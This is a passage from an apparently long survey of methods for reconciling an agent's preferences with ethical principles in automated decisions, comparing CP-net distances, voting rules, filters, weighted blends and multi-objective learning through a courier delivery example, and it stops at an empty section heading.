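In the courier example, this method could select the ethical ordering. The two paradigm cases could be a van carrying urgent medicines and a van carrying ordinary parcels. A van taking routine supplies to a pharmacy resembles the first in cargo but the second in urgency, and urgency is presumably what matters morally. A distance measure that gave more weight to cargo type would lead to the wrong ordering. So Peterson's method also depends on measuring similarity in the right respects, but it does this one step earlier than the compromise procedure.

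In *Ethics2vec*, Bontempi (2025) compares strategies, which are whole rules for making decisions. He starts from values that seem impossible to measure against each other, such as a patient's life and the cost of a treatment, and argues that aligning machines with people requires a common space in which one can measure distances. His method represents an agent's strategy as a vector, a list of numbers. It assumes the strategy is the best by some standard. If a person accepts the strategy, it must also be the best by a weighted sum of that person's own criteria, which limits what the weights can be.

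For example, suppose a medical program prescribes an expensive drug if and only if it has at least a 1 per cent chance of saving the patient's life. At exactly 1 per cent, the expected benefit must equal the cost. Anyone who endorses the program therefore values a life at 100 times the price of the drug, even if they have never put it that way. Bontempi begins with yes-or-no decisions of this kind and then discusses continuous control, as in a self-driving car.

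The same reasoning applies to the second test. Suppose each feature contributes separately to the value of a trip, and someone endorses the search that gives the courier fast-short-day. Since they prefer this trip to slow-short-day, they must think the benefit of driving fast is at least as great as its ethical drawback. Since they also prefer it to fast-short-night, they must think the benefit of driving at night is no greater than its ethical drawback. Someone who endorses slow-short-night has to hold the opposite view on both points. Choosing the feature order therefore commits the designer to one of these views, even though it looks like a technical setting. Designers can check an order by working out the trade-offs it implies and asking whether anyone would defend them.

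### When a closer option is worse

An option can closely resemble the ideal and still be a bad one, which is an objection to any distance that compares descriptions. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen gives the example of a person who prefers red wine to white and either to a mixture of the two. The mixture is closer in composition to red wine than white wine is, but this person ranks it last.

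The same difficulty arises with written opinions. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) study group decisions in which people express their views in their own words, and a program turns each text into a point in space. Standard methods place texts with similar meanings close together, but group decisions need a distance that is small when a person agrees with a text and large when they don't. The researchers find that similarity of meaning is only a rough guide to agreement. For instance, a proposal to ban night deliveries shares almost all its words with a proposal to allow them.

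An ethical CP-net with arrows can produce the same problem for the courier. Suppose the only choices are the hour and whether to switch on the van's reversing alarm. Ethically, driving by day is better than driving at night. The alarm should be on by day, to warn people in the street, and off at night, when they are asleep. The courier prefers to drive at night and dislikes the noise of the alarm at any hour. In both rankings, the hour matters more than the alarm.

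| Option | Courier's ranking | Ethical ranking | Features that differ from the ethical optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| night, alarm off | 1st | 3rd | 2 |
| night, alarm on | 2nd | 4th | 1 |
| day, alarm off | 3rd | 2nd | 1 |
| day, alarm on | 4th | 1st | 0 |

With an option threshold of 1, the search rejects a quiet night trip and accepts a night trip with the alarm on as the compromise. The accepted trip is ethically the worst of the four options, and the courier also likes it less than the quiet trip.

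Mistakes of this kind can occur only if the ethical net has arrows. Without arrows, an ethically better option has only some of a worse option's faults and no others, so its Hamming distance is always smaller. If the courier also preferred it, the search would have reached it first and accepted it. With arrows, the better option's distance may not be smaller, because whether the alarm is a fault depends on the hour. This is a serious problem for the Hamming reading, since one of the main reasons for using CP-nets in ethics is that they can express conditional principles.

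The philosopher David Estlund calls the underlying mistake the *fallacy of approximation*. In *Utopophobia* (2020), a book about ideals in political philosophy, he argues that even if an ideal is valuable, getting closer to it is not necessarily an improvement. For example, a patient who needs two drugs together may be better off with neither than with only one. Closeness may sometimes be a good guide, but someone has to check whether the features contribute to an option's value independently, and counting the features that differ cannot establish this.

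A defender of the procedure can reply that distance need not depend on descriptions, because we can measure how far down the ethical ranking an option lies. Loreggia and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2017, which was to use the distance built into a moral code to measure how far an action deviates from it. In the alarm example, the procedure accepts the quiet night trip immediately if the limit is third place, and arrives at a day trip with the alarm off if the limit is second place. No choice of limit leads to the night trip with the alarm on. More generally, if one option ranks above another in both rankings, the search reaches the higher option first and finds it closer to the ethical optimum, so it can never reject that option and accept the lower one.

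This is a good reply, and for conditional principles it seems the better way to define the option threshold, but it needs an ethical ranking that settles the important comparisons. For the parcels, the ethical ordering does not rank fast-short-day against slow-short-night. Their places of fifth and second come from a linearisation that puts speed first, and they swap places if the order is hour, route, speed.

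Counting how many options are ethically better than a given one would avoid linearising. But if the ethical net has no arrows, an option with h faults has exactly 2ʰ − 1 better options. Both compromises for the parcels have one fault, so each has one better option, and the count again puts them at the same distance. The ethical ordering can correct the Hamming distance only where it contains more information than a list of faults.

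Counting places in a dictionary ranking also weights the features very unevenly. With ten features, a fault on the first moves an option down 512 places, while a fault on the last moves it down one. A designer who accepted the ethically best tenth of the 1,024 options would forbid any fault on the first three features but allow faults on all of the last six at once. This may be right for principles with a strict order of priority. For most others, a weighted distance whose weights can depend on the values of other features would probably be fairer, though harder to specify.

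### If the ethical optimum is unavailable

The search is no longer guaranteed to end with an accepted option when circumstances rule out the ethical optimum. Suppose the courier has parcels and the depot opens only at night. Four trips remain, and the closest to the ethical optimum, slow-short-day, is slow-short-night, at a distance of 1. With a threshold of 0, the search rejects all four. The short published descriptions of the procedure do not cover this case.

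The designer could tell the program to take the closest remaining option or to find a new ethical optimum among the remaining options. The alarm example supports finding a new optimum. If that courier has to drive at night, the trip closest to the old optimum has the alarm on, but the best remaining trip has it off. A forward sweep with the hour fixed at night finds the best remaining trip directly.

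Economists know this problem from the *theory of the second best*, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. If one of the conditions for an optimum cannot be met, satisfying the others is in general no longer best. For example, switching the alarm on is right as part of a day trip, but no longer right once the trip is impossible.

However, a new optimum can make the test too permissive. For the parcels, the new optimum is slow-short-night, which differs from the courier's first choice, fast-short-night, only in speed. A threshold of 1 therefore accepts the first choice, which it rejected while the depot was open by day. The unavoidable night drive was already one difference from the old optimum, so speeding would have exceeded the threshold. Because the new optimum includes the night drive, speeding is now the only difference and the threshold allows it.

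The right choice depends on what the allowance is for. If it limits the total ethical shortfall of a trip, the designer should find the new optimum and lower the threshold by one for each feature that circumstances have forced away from its old value. This gives slow-short-night for the parcels and a quiet night trip in the alarm example. If the allowance reflects how much freedom a decider should have, the courier can reasonably object that the depot's opening hours shouldn't take it away.

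Sometimes there is no single new optimum. Suppose the city bans slow vehicles from the short route by day, which removes only slow-short-day. Fast-short-day, slow-long-day and slow-short-night then each have one fault, and the ethical ordering for parcels does not rank them. A forward sweep cannot find them, because it can fix a feature's value but cannot exclude a combination of values. The program could find them by another method and measure each option's distance from the nearest of the three. With a threshold of 0 and speed first in the courier's ranking, the search would then choose fast-short-day, so even the strictest threshold would let the courier speed.

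## When principles conflict with each other or have already been broken

The procedure measures everything against one ethical ordering, but a delivery can fall under several principles that rank the trips differently. Take the day when the city bans slow vehicles from the short route, and suppose the courier with parcels must choose among the three trips that then had one fault each. Three principles might rank them like this:

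| Principle | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | fast, short, day | slow, long, day | slow, short, night |
| Safety | slow, long, day | slow, short, night | fast, short, day |
| Clean air | slow, short, night | fast, short, day | slow, long, day |

The hour matters most for quiet, the speed for safety, and the length of the route for clean air. The long route also helps with safety because the short one passes a school, and night is better for clean air because there are no traffic jams.

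### The ranking with the least total distance

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed a rule for combining several complete rankings of the same options. It chooses the ranking with the smallest sum of unscaled Kendall tau distances to the given rankings, or several rankings if they tie.

If the trips are labelled a (fast-short-day), b (slow-long-day) and c (slow-short-night), the three principles give the rankings abc, bca and cab. The ranking abc reverses two pairs of bca and two pairs of cab, so its total is 4. The rankings bca and cab also have totals of 4, and the other three possible rankings have totals of 5, so the three principles' rankings tie for the lowest total. Two principles put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a, so every ranking contradicts at least one majority.

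Each tied ranking has a different trip at the top, so each has a different ethical optimum. Any two of the trips differ on two features, so with an option threshold of 0 or 1 the search accepts only the optimum. The courier then makes whichever trip the tie-break selects. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, the van drives fast past the school.

Kemeny's rule guarantees that an option comes first if it beats every other option by a majority. If such an option were ranked lower, swapping it with the option directly above it would reduce the total. However, a majority of principles means less than a majority of people, because nobody knows how to count principles. Suppose we split safety into pedestrian safety and cyclist safety, with the same ranking for both. The total for bca is still 4, but every other ranking now has a total of at least 6, so the split has broken the tie without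 any change in anyone's moral views.

### Voting on one feature at a time

*Sequential voting* picks one option directly from the tables of several CP-nets that share an order of features, so it doesn't need complete rankings. It is a forward sweep with a vote on each feature. The values already chosen determine which line of each table applies, and the value ranked first in most nets wins.

Suppose each principle has a CP-net without arrows that ranks the values in its best trip first. Slow, short and day each win by two votes to one. The result, slow-short-day, is not the best trip under any principle, but it differs from each principle's best trip on only one feature. It is also the ethical optimum for parcels in the earlier examples, so the ethical ordering used there could have come from such a vote. However, it is the one trip the city has banned, and the vote, like any forward sweep,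 cannot take the ban into account.

In *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, Loreggia and colleagues relate this method to the distance between profiles (sets of ballots). A voting rule is *distance rationalisable* if it always elects the winner of the nearest profile in which the voters agree. They measure the distance between two profiles of CP-nets by adding up the O-CPD between corresponding nets. Their main result is that sequential plurality voting elects the best option of the nearest profile in which all the nets are identical.

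This holds because O-CPD is a sum over table lines, so the total is smallest when every line of the common net follows the majority. A forward sweep through that net then repeats the votes one by one. Sequential voting therefore resembles Kemeny's rule, but it considers only CP-nets and uses O-CPD as its distance.

O-CPD avoids the three-way tie by applying one order of features to every net. Any two options then differ first on the same feature for all the principles, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle. But the three principles differed on which feature matters most, and the shared order removes that difference.

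Loreggia and colleagues claim the same result for a weaker kind of agreement, in which the nets share only a best option, but this seems to be wrong. Suppose there are eleven nets and two features, first speed and then hour. Six nets prefer slow and five prefer fast. All eleven prefer day for a fast trip, but five prefer night for a slow one. Sequential voting elects slow-day, by six votes to five on each feature. Reversing a net's preference over speed changes the order of four pairs of options, and reversing its preference over hour for one speed changes one. Making slow-day everyone's favourite therefore changes 5 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 25 pairs, while making fast-day everyone's favourite changes only 6 × 4 = 24.

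They also consider profiles in which a majority of nets share a best option, and argue that the nearest such profile is always the original one. That cannot be right in general either, because each of the courier's three principles has a different best option.

### Merging several CP-nets into one

Sequential voting returns a single option, but the first test of the compromise procedure needs a whole ethical ordering. Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets*, study how to merge several CP-nets with the same two-valued features into one. They compare only pairs of options that differ in a single feature, and try to minimize the total number of times the merged net and an original net rank a pair differently. They can treat each feature's table separately.

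For example, suppose three principles about speed have these tables:

- slow is always better
- slow is better by day, fast at night
- slow is better on the short route, fast on the long one

The best merged table follows the majority in each of the four situations. It favours slow driving except on the long route at night, and differs from the three principles three times in total. It must have both the hour and the route as parents, although no original table has more than one parent. The number of parents can keep growing as principles are added, and each extra parent doubles the size of the table. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that the best table can be exponentially larger than the originals combined, so no fast method can always produce it.

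Ali and colleagues analyse a fast alternative, which picks, for each feature, the original table with the smallest total disagreement. They prove that if every feature has at most one parent in each original net, as in all tree-shaped CP-nets, the total is at most 4/3 of the smallest possible. The speed example reaches this limit, because each of the three tables disagrees with each of the other two in two situations, giving a total of 4 when the smallest possible is 3. For CP-nets in general, the total is only guaranteed to be at most twice the smallest possible.

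The factor of 4/3 limits the number of disagreements but not how serious they are. Picking one table also means that one principle determines everything about a feature. If the program picks the first table here, both exceptions for fast driving disappear.

The merged net can also contain a cycle. One principle may make the preferred speed depend on the hour while another makes the preferred hour depend on the speed, and the program may take one table from each. The forward sweep then has no feature to start from. Designers who want to use the merged net in the compromise procedure should therefore require all the original nets to share an order of features.

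### Ranking the principles themselves

Voting gives all principles equal weight, but many people would put safety above quiet. *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule called *multi-criteria lex-cel*. The rule takes a ranking of values, with ties allowed, and a grade for how each option affects each value, on a scale such as −2 (very harmful) to +2 (very beneficial). It returns a complete ranking of the options, possibly with ties.

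The rule begins with the most important group of equally ranked values. It counts how many of them an option affects at +2 and subtracts the number at −2, then does the same for +1 and −1. It repeats this for each following group, which gives every option a list of numbers. The rule then ranks two options by the first number on which their lists differ.

Suppose safety and quiet are equally important and clean air comes below them. With some invented grades, the courier's three trips come out like this:

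| Trip | Safety | Quiet | Clean air | List of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow, long, day | +2 | +1 | −1 | 1, 1, 0, −1 |
| slow, short, night | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| fast, short, day | −2 | +2 | +1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The slow trip by the long route has the best first number. The other two trips tie on safety and quiet combined, so they are ranked by clean air.

Serramia and colleagues prove that an option ranks above another exactly when it does better at the most important level on which they differ. This follows almost directly from how the rule works. No number of mild benefits can therefore offset one severe harm to an equally important value, and no gain on a less important value can offset a loss on a more important one.

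They defend this strictness with an example about hospital admissions, in which the right to life ranks above austerity. Their rule selects admitting everyone. Adding up numerical scores instead favors admitting the young, by 0.6 to 0.5, because admitting everyone costs so much. But the researchers chose these scores, and slightly different ones would have reversed the result, which makes the example less decisive. Strict priority would also, implausibly, accept any loss on lower-ranked values, however large, for the slightest gain on the highest one.

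### A middle ground between statements

All these methods produce an answer even when the principles have little in common. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, look instead for what the parties to a disagreement could accept. Each party supplies a set of statements of the form "I prefer this option to that one", and the result is another set of statements, which has to meet five conditions:

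1. It is consistent, and at least one possible ranking would violate it.
2. If all the parties' statements are consistent together, it is equivalent to their union.
3. Each statement in it is compatible with every single statement by any party.
4. Each statement in it follows from what at least one party said.
5. No stronger set of statements meets the first four conditions.

One example comes from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom to save in a car accident. One person would save one adult and four children rather than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another would do the opposite. Both could still accept that, without the dogs, saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children, since the second person may care most about dogs.

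There may be no middle ground, or there may be several. Suppose one party prefers a delivery that is only safe to one that is only cheap, and one that is only quiet to one that is only punctual. The other party has the opposite preferences. If each party ranks the four qualities by importance, the first must prefer a safe and quiet delivery to a cheap and punctual one, and the second must prefer the reverse. Either conclusion can be part of a middle ground, because each is compatible with any *single* statement by the other party. But each contradicts the other party's two statements taken together, so a middle ground that includes it favors one party over the other. George and Ozaki acknowledge that their third condition allows this, and leave open whether a stricter condition would work better.

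When parties compare options one feature at a time, in order of importance, a program can quickly check whether a middle ground exists, but the known method for constructing one takes exponential time. That middle ground may also be too incomplete to identify an ethical optimum. The compromise procedure could then use it only to exclude options that everyone can agree are worse than another available one.

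### Duties that follow a broken duty

Some principles apply only after someone has broken another one. A supplier ought to deliver on time, and one who doesn't ought to tell the customer and pay compensation. Logicians call the second kind of duty a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, discuss a version of a classic puzzle about an imaginary town of cat lovers with these rules:

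- Nobody may have a dog.
- If there is no dog, there must be no fence.
- If there is a dog, there must be a fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- People may have a cat or not, as they like.

The rules make sense, but standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation, cannot express them. In that logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, where everyone does as they should. The ideal versions of this town have no dogs and no fences, so nobody can have a duty to put up a fence. The logic also separates worlds only into ideal and non-ideal, so it cannot express that having a dog behind a fence is better than having a dog without a fence.

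A CP-net can, because it ranks the imperfect options too. The preference about the fence simply depends on whether there is a dog. If we assume that all fences are white, worsening flips rank the four combinations completely:

| Option | Place in the town's ranking | Features that differ from the optimum | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| no dog, no fence | 1st | 0 | 0 |
| no dog, fence | 2nd | 1 | 1 |
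| dog, fence | 3rd | 2 | 1 |
| dog, no fence | 4th | 1 | 2 |

*How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* (Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues, 2022) adds a resident called Bob, who owns a golden retriever but agrees that dogs need fences. If his second choice is the dog without a fence and he fails the first test, a search with an option threshold of one differing feature rejects his first choice and accepts his second. Bob would then take down his fence, which is worse for him and gives the town its worst option. The courier's reversing alarm caused the same kind of mistake, but the reason is easier to see here. Keeping the dog brings a new duty into force, but the Hamming distance still compares Bob with people who have no dog.

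Counting broken rules would give Bob the right answer, since a dog behind a fence breaks only one rule. But counting can fail when one violation triggers several duties. Suppose dog owners must have both a fence and a leash, and everyone else must have neither. A person with a fence and a leash but no dog breaks two rules, while a dog owner with both breaks only the rule against having a dog, yet the CP-net ranks the person without a dog higher. Limiting how low an option can be in the ethical ranking avoids both mistakes, provided the ranking is complete enough.

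If Bob already has the dog and will not give it up, the result of a forward sweep with the dog held fixed is that he should put up a white fence. The net does not allow the inference that Bob ought to have no fence because there ought to be no dog and, without a dog, there ought to be no fence. Blocking this inference is an advantage for a fallback procedure, because Bob would otherwise have both a duty to put up a fence and a duty not to. Loreggia and colleagues, however, list it as a limitation of the approach.

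### Permission and silence

An ordinary CP-net can represent the rules about dogs and fences, but it cannot represent the rule about cats because a CP-net requires a strict preference for every feature. It also cannot represent the absence of a rule. For example, the town has no rule about bobcats, and its residents disagree about whether that means anyone may keep one.

Calegari and colleagues use *CP-nets with indifference*, whose tables can contain ties and leave lines out. The 2022 paper uses *GCP-nets* (generalised CP-nets), whose tables can be incomplete or contradictory. Both translate rules in the same way. An obligation becomes a strict preference, with arrows from the features it depends on. Freedom to do something or not becomes a tie, and a feature without a rule gets no line in the table. In the resulting ordering, having a cat and not having one are equally good, while no chain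 of comparisons connects any option with a bobcat to any option without one.

The town no longer has a single ethical optimum, because eight of the 32 options have no option ranked above them. All eight have no dog and no fence, but they differ on the cat, the bobcat and the fence colour, which is still listed when there is no fence. If the program picked one of the eight as the optimum, it might count a permitted cat as a fault. Measuring the distance to the nearest of the eight avoids this, but it ignores the colour of fences that do exist. A dog behind a white fence and a dog behind a brown one are both two features away, although the brown fence breaks an extra rule.

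Allowing alternatives causes another difficulty. Suppose the town now allows dogs if they are behind a fence or on a leash. Loreggia and colleagues write this as two rules: a dog without a fence needs a leash, and a dog without a leash needs a fence. This creates a cycle in which the fence and the leash each depend on the other, so an ordinary forward sweep cannot choose either, even with the dog held fixed.

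The first test also needs changes. The 2022 paper notes that nobody had yet defined a distance for GCP-nets, and suggests applying existing measures to the orderings they induce. But if we add the usual penalty of 0.5 whenever one ordering ties two options and the other ranks them, every pair that differs only in the cat increases the distance between the town's rules and the preferences of a resident who wants one. These pairs should add nothing, because the rules explicitly leave that choice to the resident.

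## Other rules for the same conflict

With parcels on board, speed as the first feature and an option threshold of one differing feature, the compromise procedure lets the courier drive fast by the short route in the daytime. Other rules can settle the same conflict, and some need much less information. To compare them, suppose that the courier and the ethical principles both take the features in the order speed, route, hour. This gives two complete rankings:

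| Trip | Courier's place | Ethical place | Sum | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, short, night | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| fast, short, day | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| fast, long, night | 3 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| fast, long, day | 4 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| slow, short, night | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| slow, short, day | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| slow, long, night | 7 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| slow, long, day | 8 | 3 | 11 | 8 |

### Ethics first

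An ethics-first rule picks the option ranked highest ethically and uses preferences only to break ties. In the courier example, it picks slow-short-day, the courier's sixth choice. The rule only requires finding the ethical optimum, and it guarantees that no available trip is ethically better than the one chosen. The compromise search gives the same result when its option threshold is 0.

An ethics-first rule is less harsh when the principles leave more open. In the town of cat lovers, having a cat ties with not having one, so the rule lets every resident decide. But a program has to distinguish a tie from a missing comparison. Otherwise, on the day the city bans slow vehicles from the short route, the courier could choose fast-short-day as if it tied with the other two trips with one fault, although the principles never rank speeding as equal to driving at night.

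### Adding the ranks, or looking at the worse one

A natural way to treat the two sides equally is to choose the option with the smallest sum of ranks. With two rankings, this amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each ranking. In the parcels case, all four short trips tie with a sum of 7.

The tie follows from the structure of the rankings. In a dictionary ranking of three two-valued features, a disliked value lowers an option by four places on the first feature, two on the second and one on the third. Driving fast lowers an option four places in the ethical ranking, and driving slowly lowers it four places in the courier's, so the speed adds four to the sum either way. The hour likewise always adds one. The sum therefore depends only on the route, on which the two sides already agree. If two nets have no arrows, share an order of features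 and conflict on k of them, the sum always leaves 2ᵏ options tied.

The sum works better when the two sides put different features first. If the courier's order is hour, speed, route, slow-short-night wins outright with a sum of 5, and each side gets its choice on the feature it ranks highest. However, using the sum gives the courier a reason to lie. A courier who really puts speed first could report the ranking fast-short-night, fast-long-night, fast-long-day, fast-short-day, slow-long-night, slow-long-day, slow-short-night, slow-short-day. The courier's favourite, fast-short-night, then wins because its sum is still 7 and every other trip now has at least 9. Lying brings no such reward under the compromise search.

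If we choose the smallest worst rank instead, fast-short-day and slow-short-night tie at 5. We can find them by going down both rankings one place at a time until they share an option, a method that Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour call fallback bargaining. It guarantees each side an option in its top n/2 + 1 of n options (rounding n/2 down), because two lists of that length must overlap. That is fifth place at worst for eight trips and 513th for 1,024 options. The guarantee is the same for ethics as for the courier, which is hard to defend if the option in fifth place on the ethical ranking involves a serious wrong.

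The results of both rules also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose roadworks rule out fast-long-night, the ethically worst trip. The two slow trips by the short route each move up one place in the courier's ranking, so their sums fall to 6 while the fast ones stay at 7. The worst-rank rule now picks slow-short-night alone. If the roadworks rule out slow-long-day instead, the fast trips lead with sums of 6 and the worst-rank rule picks fast-short-day. The compromise search avoids this problem when it uses the Hamming distance, because removing a trip other than the optimum doesn't change the other trips' distances from it.

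### Forbidding some options and leaving the rest free

A filter deletes the forbidden options and lets the decider choose freely among the rest. It needs only a yes or no for each option, and it guarantees that the decider never takes a forbidden one. But everything depends on where the line is. The penalties from earlier (5 for driving fast, 4 for driving at night, 2 for the long route) show how the courier's choice changes with the largest total penalty allowed:

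| Largest penalty allowed | Courier's choice |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | slow, short, day |
| 4 | slow, short, night |
| 5 to 8 | fast, short, day |
| 9 or more | fast, short, night |

The compromise search with a weighted distance gives the same results, but a filter can exclude options without using distance. For example, a ban on combining speeding with night driving would leave fast-short-day as the courier's choice without any numbers.

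*Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways in which strict rules go wrong. Following a rule can lead to an unacceptable result, often because it breaks another rule, or no rule applies because nobody foresaw the circumstances. Aristotle argued that a judge also needs the virtue of equity, the ability to correct or supplement the law where it fails. A filter lacks this ability, so somebody would have to be able to overrule it.

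Filters also need adjusting when an option's outcome is uncertain. Almost any trip the van makes carries some risk of an accident, so a filter that banned every trip that could hurt someone would rule out nearly all of them. Greene and colleagues propose *chance constraints*, which limit the probability of breaking an ethical rule. The designer then has to choose an acceptable probability as well as a rule.

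### Blending the two with a weight

A weighted blend scores each option on preference and ethics, then picks the option with the highest weighted average. Preference has weight σ and ethics has weight 1 − σ. Suppose driving fast is worth 6 to the courier and driving at night is worth 2, with the same ethical penalties as above. The courier drives fast when 6σ exceeds 5(1 − σ), which requires σ above about 0.45, and drives at night when 2σ exceeds 4(1 − σ), which requires σ above about 0.67. As σ rises, the choice changes from slow-short-day to fast-short-day and then to fast-short-night.

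Slow-short-night does not win at any weight, although no other trip beats it on both preference and ethics. It has a penalty of 4 and is worth 2, whereas fast-short-day has a penalty of 5 and is worth 6, so any weight on the courier's wishes high enough to justify night driving also justifies speeding. Weighted averages in general cannot select some reasonable compromises, and a designer who wants one of them has to use a different rule.

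### A slider tested on films and a blood thinner

*Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019) tests a blend in which a program has to learn both scores. The paper uses a *contextual bandit*, a standard model of repeated choice. In each round, the program receives information (the context), picks one of several actions and learns the reward for that action only. It has to balance trying unfamiliar actions against repeating those that have given high rewards.

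In an initial teaching phase, their program picks actions and a teacher marks each one as allowed or not. After that, the program gets feedback only about rewards. It uses *Thompson sampling*, which keeps a range of plausible estimates for each action, draws one at random and acts as if it were correct. The program makes two draws for each action, one for the reward and one for how acceptable the teacher would find the action. It weights the first by σ and the second by 1 − σ, and takes the action with the highest total.

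For the first experiment, the researchers used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, limited to 100 users and 1,000 films, and filled in the missing ratings by prediction. They assigned ages to the users at random and made up rules about which age groups should not see which genres. The program was given a film and had to choose a user to recommend it to. The second experiment used patient records for warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose is hard to judge. The program chose a low, medium or high dose, or no dose, and earned a reward for the correct choice. The researchers added two invented patient features and a rule that patients with both should not get the drug.

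The table gives averages over five runs in which the program picked actions at random during the teaching phase and received 100,000 examples. Regret is the average shortfall from the best possible reward, so lower is better.

| Program | Regret, films | Violations in 50,000 | Regret, warfarin | Violations in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rules | 0.229 | 0 | 0.526 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 0.277 | 0 | 0.755 | 143 |
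| σ = 0.25 | 0.222 | 5 | 0.525 | 170 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 | 0.392 | 4,151 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 | 0.367 | 4,997 |
| σ = 1 | 0.181 | 27,654 | 0.367 | 5,114 |

At σ = 0.25 the program does about as well as one given the rules in advance, and it rarely breaks them. Its regret is slightly lower for films, but this is probably noise, because the regret of the program given the rules varies between 0.207 and 0.229 across the film experiments even though it doesn't use the teacher's examples.

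The same weight gives very different results in the two experiments. At σ = 0.5, the film program breaks a rule in 0.4 per cent of rounds, while the warfarin program does so in 21 per cent, about four fifths as often as a program that ignores the rules. This is probably because the film program has 100 users to choose from and can usually find a permitted one who will like the film. When a patient shouldn't have warfarin, only one action is permitted, and that action yields no reward. A designer cannot know in advance which kind of case they have, so a weight that worked well in one setting may work badly in another.

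More teaching did not always reduce violations either. When the program also used Thompson sampling in the teaching phase, its warfarin violations at σ = 0.25 rose from 1,488 with 5,000 examples to 4,714 with 100,000. Perhaps it kept choosing actions it already rated as allowed and learned too little about the others. In places, the paper's text reports better results than its tables. For example, the text gives about 1,500 violations for 50,000 examples, but the table gives 2,705. One would want an ethical constraint to guarantee a limit on the number of violations, but Balakrishnan and colleagues prove upper limits only on the regret.

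Rossi and Mattei present this slider as an example of learning ethics from data, and the compromise procedure as an example of writing ethics down as rules. Both methods keep preferences and ethics separate until a choice is made. Rossi and Loreggia see two benefits in this: the designer can decide how to combine them, and they can come from different people, such as a child and a parent. The slider needs only examples, not an ethical ordering, but nobody can tell by inspecting it which trade-offs it will make.

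In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) extend the approach to sequences of actions, using a bandit algorithm that combines several learned strategies. In *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2022) replace the weighted average with a psychological model of choice, where attention moves between competing considerations while a preference builds up. They report that this model imitates the decisions of people recruited online better than a weighted average does. That makes it useful for predicting people's decisions, but doesn't settle whether a program should copy their trade-offs.

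### Securing ethics up to a level

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Multi-objective* reinforcement learning gives it several rewards, such as one for speed and one for safety. The designer needs a rule for comparing results that are better on one objective and worse on another. A weighted sum is the usual choice, and *thresholded lexicographic ordering* is an alternative.

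The thresholded rule ranks the objectives and sets a threshold for each one except the last. It treats all options that meet the first objective's threshold as equally good on that objective, then uses the next objective to choose among them. If no option meets the threshold, the rule selects the one that comes closest.

Suppose the courier puts ethics first and considers a penalty of 4 or less good enough. Three trips qualify: slow-short-day, slow-long-day and slow-short-night. The courier likes slow-short-night best, so the rule picks it, a compromise that no weighted average could reach. If the depot opens only at night and the limit is 3, no trip qualifies. A filter would then return no trip, but the rule picks slow-short-night because it has the lowest available penalty. Thresholded ordering is therefore very close to the compromise search with a weighted distance, and it also covers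 cases where every option is too far from the ideal.

One can also put preference first. If the courier would accept any of their top four trips, the courier takes the most ethical of the four, fast-short-day. This rule protects the decider's preferences but puts no limit on how unethical the result can be, so it seems suitable only when all the options are fairly harmless.

Under this rule, even the smallest gain in preference justifies raising the penalty up to the limit, but no gain justifies exceeding the limit by even one point. Sequences of decisions are harder to handle. If the limit of 4 applies to a whole day's deliveries, whether the courier may drive the last one at night depends on the earlier ones, so the program has to keep a running total. If the outcomes are uncertain, a strategy that meets the limit on average can still far exceed it on some days.

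### Learning what different groups value

Recent work tries to learn the objectives and their weights from people. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people roughly agree on what a value such as safety means but differ in how much it matters to them. People compare pairs of action sequences, choosing which is better for each value and which they prefer overall. From these answers, a program learns one reward for each value, sorts people into groups, and finds a set of weights and a strategy for each group.

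They prefer comparisons to recordings of good behaviour because a program trained only on good behaviour may learn to identify the best actions without learning how to rank the others. This ranking matters for compromises, which are by definition not somebody's first choice.

They tested the method on simulated people in two artificial environments. In one, firefighters balance professionalism against proximity, a value that favours saving lives no matter what. In the other, a car must balance arriving, safety and comfort. They measured how well a group's weights fit its members using something close to a Kendall tau distance over a sample of pairs. The group's ranking agreed with the member's on 97 per cent of test pairs for the firefighters and 91 per cent for the car, compared with 92 and 89 per cent for an earlier method.

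A simpler version learned only from a fixed set of comparisons. It matched the simulated firefighters' preferences on 91.5 per cent of test pairs, but its strategies were so bad that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judged it to have failed. This illustrates the earlier objection that similar rankings can still lead to very different choices.

The tests provide little evidence about how well the method would work for real people, because the researchers gave every simulated person fixed weights for it to recover. Someone who insists on a certain level of safety and cares only about speed after that has no such weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave for future work value systems that are not weighted sums or that change with the context. The learned strategies were also not always the best available. For the firefighters, only 47 per cent of the groups' strategies were among those that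 no other strategy beats on both values.

Learning a group's values also sets no ethical limit. In one run, the program found a group of firefighters with a weight of 1 on professionalism and 0 on proximity. It would give that group a strategy that places no weight on saving lives at all costs. A designer who objects would still need an ethical ordering or a filter from another source.

### Fuzzy rules and three points of view

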